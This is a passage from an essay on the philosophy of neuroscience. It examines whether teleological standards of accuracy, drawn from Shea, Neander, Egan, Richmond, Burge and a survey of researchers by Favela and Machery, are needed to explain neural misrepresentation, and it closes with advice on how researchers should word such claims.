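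A defender of Shea can reply that this leaves out why firing in those cells leads to licking. During training, the cells fired when the mouse was in the reward zone, and licking there brought sugar. If they had fired at random points along the track, licking in response would mostly have brought nothing, and the mouse would presumably not have learned to do it. The past correspondence between the firing and the mouse's position therefore explains why the mouse now licks when the cells fire, and the loss of that correspondence explains why it gets no sugar. On Shea's theory, past successes of this kind stabilise an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his detailed argument that content has explanatory value among the theory's attractions.

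The causes-only column could also include all of this history. But anyone who singled out the history of correspondence as the part that mattered, and then compared the present firing with it, would be using a standard of accuracy, even if they didn't call it that.

Robert Rupert disputes Shea's view of what representational explanations are supposed to explain. There is some reason to doubt that they are always supposed to explain success and failure. When the monkeys tested by Fetsch and colleagues saw only randomly moving dots, neither answer was wrong, but a current in area MT still biased their choices, and the experimenters wanted to explain this bias.

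Content can help explain which action the animal chose, rather than whether the action succeeded. The monkeys chose the answer that would have been right if the dots had been moving in the neurons' preferred direction. Misrepresentation explains failures that, like these, would have been sensible in a different situation. This also separates misdirected behaviour from mere disruption. A current that made a monkey's eyes jerk about would spoil its answers too, and those errors would have just as complete a physical cause, but the jerks wouldn't suit any way the dots might have been moving.

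### Healthy systems and damaged ones

Karen Neander bases her case for a standard on how physiologists work. A physiologist explains how kidneys produce urine by describing how a kidney works when its parts do what they are for. She then explains a diseased kidney by saying which part has stopped doing so and what follows. Neander thinks neuroscientists explain perception in the same way, except that the parts they describe process information.

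Ewert's toads with a damaged thalamus snap at large moving objects. We explain this by taking the explanation of the healthy toad and removing the thalamus's normal restraint on the optic tectum. There are far more ways for a brain to malfunction than to work properly, and someone who treated neither toad as the standard could describe both but would have to start again with every new injury.

Even philosophers who define mental states by their causes and effects have often relied on a similar standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they tended to speak of a state's "characteristic" or "normal" causal role, sometimes specifically to allow for illness.

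However, the comparison between the toads may need only a typical toad, not a properly functioning one, so someone who defines abnormality statistically could use it too. Physiologists also attribute functions to kidneys, which aren't true or false about anything, so their practice supports the use of functions more directly than the use of content. Neander gets from functions to content through the further claim that perceptual systems have the function of responding to particular things, and that claim needs its own defence.

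### A broken correlation or a new content

Baker, Lansdell and Kording think that without a standard of accuracy we can't tell whether a neural signal has gone wrong or merely changed. They describe misrepresentation as a case where the usual correlation breaks down but "the neurons are used as they normally are", which leads to inappropriate behaviour. They argue that researchers who ignore purpose have no principled way to pick out such cases.

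Suppose that a neuron in a young owl's optic tectum responds to sounds from straight ahead. After the owl has spent several weeks wearing prisms that shift its view by 23 degrees, the neuron responds to sounds 23 degrees to one side. We could say that the neuron still represents a sound straight ahead and is now regularly wrong, or that it has come to represent a sound 23 degrees to one side and is right. Its responses correlate as reliably with the new location as they did with the old one, so we can't choose between these descriptions from the recordings alone.

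The owl still uses the neuron's firing in the same way, although the neuron's connection with sounds has changed. When the neuron fires, the owl faces straight ahead and so misses the source of the sound. If the point of turning towards a sound is to find what made it, the neuron misrepresents the sound's location. If the owl had instead learned to turn 23 degrees whenever the neuron fired, it would have found the source, and we would have good reason to say that the neuron's content had changed.

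This gives researchers something definite to look for, but they also need to know what the owl's turning is for. The fact that an owl keeps using a signal in the same way doesn't alone show that the signal is wrong, because an owl that wasn't trying to find anything could face straight ahead without making a mistake.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan agrees that talking about content is useful, but denies that content belongs to the scientific theory itself. As Richmond explains in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, forthcoming in *Synthese*, Egan thinks the theory describes brain activity without mentioning representation. Scientists then add a gloss in terms of content, which helps them communicate and connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain.

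Suppose that a mouse walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, and that a circuit in its brain adds up these movements to find the way home. The circuit computes

(3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4),

and reverses the result to get (−3, −4), a straight path of 5 metres. For Egan, the theory proper would be that the circuit adds and reverses vectors. That the numbers stand for metres of ground would be part of the gloss.

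Now suppose an experimenter interferes with the circuit's input, so that it receives 8 instead of 4. It computes (3, 8), reverses it, and sends the mouse to a spot 4 metres south of its nest. The circuit's arithmetic is correct. To explain why the mouse missed the nest, we have to compare the 8 with the 4 metres the mouse actually walked, and this comparison belongs to what Egan calls the gloss.

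Egan can accept all of this, since the purpose of the gloss is to connect the computation with the mouse's ability to get home. The remaining disagreement is whether something we need to explain the mouse's failure is part of the theory or only an addition to it. Richmond reports a dilemma that critics such as Neander and William Ramsey have raised for views like Egan's. If calling something a representation is only a convenience, the view is hard to distinguish from the claim that brains don't represent anything. If the term describes a real and important relation between the circuit and the ground, an ordinary theory of representation could describe that relation too.

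### Richmond's alternative

Richmond asks what the idea of representation allows neuroscientists to do, and thinks many philosophers have been answering the wrong question. They notice that neuroscientists use the idea in their explanations, assume that it works by attributing a special property to parts of the brain, and then try to say what that property is.

Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach could describe its voltages one by one, but they would understand more by treating some of the voltages as 1s and 0s and some of the circuits as logic gates. They would then be using the structure of logic as a model of the causes inside the machine. Researchers have similarly described a pin and slot inside the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon, in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion.

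Richmond thinks neuroscientists use the animal's surroundings in the same way. The distances and directions a mouse has travelled determine its shortest way home. A researcher who treats neurons as representing those distances and directions can use the geometry of the journey as a model of what happens in the brain. This can produce true claims about causes in the brain even if nobody can define representation, just as an ecologist can correctly say that a loss of trees reduced the number of fish without being able to define "tree" or "fish".

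No brain matches such a model perfectly. If we model the fusiform face area as sorting objects into faces and other things, its response to an electrical socket doesn't fit. In Richmond's view, calling the response a misrepresentation marks it as a deviation from the pattern the model is meant to capture, much as mineralogists call a crystal imperfect. Researchers can then leave the deviation out of the model, as they might with mistakes caused by boredom, or study it because it reveals how face perception works. Richmond therefore thinks it seldom matters exactly what counts as a misrepresentation. If someone built a fake face that nobody could tell from a real one, the useful question would be what our response to it revealed about the brain, not whether the response was an error.

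Scientific reasons still constrain what researchers can say a neuron represents. Richmond discusses neurons in the hippocampus whose activity correlates with both an animal's location and the direction it is about to turn. The correlation with turning exists only because animals tend to move to one side before they turn, which is a good scientific reason to model the neurons as representing location.

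This is a persuasive account of how scientists choose models, but it is less helpful with misdirected behaviour, because an imperfect crystal hasn't failed to get anything it needed. Richmond says we want to explain the "striking success" of face recognition, and success has to be success at something. A researcher who counts recognising faces as the success, rather than responding to facelike arrangements, seems to be relying on what people need the ability for.

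Richmond could accept this and say that purpose is one of our reasons for studying an ability, not part of what representation is. Richmond also allows that evolution makes this sort of model more likely to work, because it can shape brains to fit their surroundings, but denies that a history of selection is necessary or sufficient for the model to succeed. This position is compatible with the advice that researchers should state the purpose they are assuming, but it conflicts with the claim that they need a theory of content before they can use the word "misrepresentation" in a good explanation.

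### Bacteria, plants and perceptual constancy

Tyler Burge objects that teleological theories find representations in plants and bacteria, where the representations explain nothing. His objection rests on the principle that we should attribute representations to an organism only if they have a role in distinctively psychological explanations. Millikan's theory is especially vulnerable to this objection because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it arguably implies that every living thing has representations.

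When a bar magnet leads one of Dretske's bacteria to its death, the pull on the bacterium's internal magnets explains where it goes, and the past usefulness of those magnets explains why it has them. Adding that the bacterium misrepresents where the safe water is does not seem to explain anything more about its behaviour.

Some defenders of teleological accounts accept that simple organisms have representations. Marc Artiga argues that Burge's objection assumes that teleological accounts are wrong about such organisms, and separately argues that it is useful to describe them as representing. Shea defends a more moderate position, but Todd Ganson doubts that Shea's distinction between systems that represent and systems that don't makes an important difference to explanation.

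Peter Schulte has a different reply, which takes over Burge's own test. Burge thinks that perception begins with constancies, which are abilities to keep track of a feature of an object while its effect on the senses changes. Size constancy is an example. The angle that a person takes up in your field of view, measured in radians, is roughly her height divided by her distance:

- An adult 1.8 metres tall, standing 12 metres away, takes up 1.8 / 12 = 0.15 radians.
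- A child 0.9 metres tall, standing 6 metres away, takes up 0.9 / 6 = 0.15 radians.

The adult and the child produce images of the same height on your retina, but you normally see that one is taller. In a simplified model, your visual system estimates each person's distance and multiplies it by the angle. If it wrongly places the adult 6 metres away, it gets 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 metres, and she looks as small as the child.

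In this example, content seems to add something to the explanation. You can see the adult as 1.8 metres tall from many distances, although the image on your retina is different each time. A single explanation that mentioned her height would cover all these cases, whereas we would need a separate entry for every distance if we mentioned only the images. The model also explains why you mistakenly saw her as 0.9 metres tall, and not as 1.2 or 3, since your visual system took her to be half as far away as she was.

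Schulte suggests that a teleological theory could require any system that produces sensory representations to have a constancy mechanism, and hold that other kinds of representation depend on sensory ones. The magnets inside a bacterium have no such mechanism, so the theory would no longer imply that they misrepresent anything. Patrick Butlin proposes a less demanding requirement. He suggests that the system that uses the representation must have one process that generates behaviour and a distinct process that fits the behaviour to the surroundings.

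Such requirements answer Burge's charge, but they may rule out some apparent cases of misrepresentation. If the hairs a cockroach uses to detect moving air have no constancy mechanism, then on Schulte's proposal the cockroach doesn't literally misrepresent a draught as a predator. Its escape system would only have done something it wasn't for. Accepting the proposal also means conceding that having a purpose isn't enough to make a state a representation. But we still seem to need a purpose to call the answer of 0.9 metres wrong, unless Burge is right that perceptual accuracy is a standard of its own.

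### What researchers say

Favela and Machery's survey suggests that neuroscientists don't readily talk about misrepresentation, at least when the evidence is limited. We might expect them to do so if accuracy mattered as much to explanation as its defenders think.

To recruit respondents, Favela and Machery (2023) sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. After excluding some respondents, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States. Because the respondents chose to take part, they may not be typical of their fields.

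Each respondent read four short descriptions of invented experiments in which scientists recorded the brain's response to pictures. After each one, they rated six phrases describing the response from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three phrases ("represents", "is about" and "identifies") implied that the activity was about something. Two ("responds to" and "processes") were causal, and the last was "carries information about". For the fourth experiment, respondents rated whether the brain had got something wrong in each of these ways.

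| What the experiment described | Result |
|---|---|
| A response to faces in either one neuron or a whole brain area | It made little difference which of these respondents read about. |
| An area that responded only to faces, or to faces and houses | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces. The difference for neuroscientists was too small to be significant. |
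| An area that only correlated with a stimulus, or also belonged to a wider network | The wider network had no detectable effect on the use of "represents". |
| A face area that responded once to a house | Neuroscientists and psychologists were on average unwilling to say that it misrepresented the house. |

In the first three experiments, neuroscientists and psychologists were more willing to say that the brain responded to a stimulus, or carried information about it, than that it represented it. Their average answer for "represents" was neutral, and the answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Favela and Machery take this as a sign of uncertainty.

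Favela and Machery also think that the answers about the house may reflect a failure to distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. But scientists may want more evidence before they call a brain response a mistake. When a reader suggested this in a discussion of Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”* (2024), one of the two replied that the data couldn't exclude it, and added that the face area is well known for its role in processing faces and that reacting to a house doesn't seem to be what it should be doing. That is a judgement about the area's purpose, which the respondents may have been less willing to make from one stray response. As the paper describes the scenario, nobody mistook a house for a face, so there was no misdirected behaviour to explain.

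In a commentary on Favela and Machery, Richmond objects that the design of their survey doesn't suit its goal. This fits Richmond's general view that it is more useful to study what scientists do with a concept than what they think falls under it. A neuroscientist who hesitates over a short description might still use the idea of misrepresentation effectively in her research.

In another commentary, Baker suggests changing the experiment about networks so that some respondents read that the activity has a role in a small process found in only one species, and others read that it has a role in a large, evolutionarily old one. The second description hints that the activity matters for survival, without mentioning error. If it made people more willing to say "represents", that would be evidence that scientists do connect representation with purpose. Baker accepts that it would be better to drop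 the word if neuroscientists had no interest in states that could be wrong, but would rather reform it because psychology and neuroscience also aim to explain "the foibles and fantasies of thinking beings".

Favela and Machery have become more tolerant of the word "representation". In 2022, their preprint *The Untenable Status Quo* argued that researchers seemed to use it in unclear and confused ways. The published paper called the concept possibly imprecise and proposed reforming or eliminating it. By 2024, they doubted that either would succeed, since scientists pay little attention to philosophers' definitions and have no widely accepted alternative to the word. They added a third option, living with the imprecision, as biologists have done with "gene", because a looser concept can be easier to share between disciplines.

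In *Where did real representations go*, Krakauer reports that some researchers have argued that scientists should even encourage imprecision about representation, and calls this a sad fate for such an important concept. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa are less worried. In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, they regard the ambiguity as a sign that the science is still developing.

Using "representation" loosely may well be harmless when researchers from different fields are only pointing to the same phenomenon, but it is more of a problem when someone uses the word to explain a mistake. For example, saying that neural activity "misrepresented the house" explains nothing if the speaker means only that the activity usually occurs with faces.

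### What an investigator can do differently

A researcher who claims that neural activity misrepresents something should first state what she assumes the activity is for, and why. Baker and colleagues recommend saying whether the assumption rests on the history of the activity, on the animal's present goals or on both. The answer can change whether the activity counts as misrepresentation. For example, the laser causes the place cells to misrepresent if learning gave them their purpose, but they may misrepresent throughout the experiment if only evolution did.

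It would help if researchers stated the purpose before looking at the errors. Otherwise they can choose a purpose afterwards that makes an error count as a success, or the reverse.

She should then look for a pattern in the errors, because different contents predict different mistakes. Suppose she suspects that the cells for the reward zone carry an instruction to lick rather than represent a location. She could move the sugar to another part of the track, let the mouse learn the new arrangement, and check that the cells still fire in the old zone. If they carry an instruction to lick, activating them should still make the mouse lick. If they represent the old location, activating them should make the mouse behave as though it were in a place where licking no longer brings sugar. She couldn't distinguish between these possibilities from a single stray response, like the one to the house.

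When she can't support a purpose or find a pattern of errors, she can still report what she has found in weaker words:

| What the evidence shows | What she can say |
|---|---|
| The cells fire when the mouse is in the reward zone | The activity correlates with the reward zone, or carries information about it |
| Activating the cells also makes the mouse lick | The activity correlates with the reward zone and contributes to licking |
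| The mouse's mistakes also fit a content that she can defend by what the activity is for | The activity represents that the mouse is in the reward zone, and the laser makes it misrepresent |

"Encodes" is a poor choice for the first two rows because readers may take it as a claim about content, even though it sounds more cautious than "represents". Baker and colleagues point out that neuroscientists sometimes use the ideas of a neural code and a representation interchangeably.
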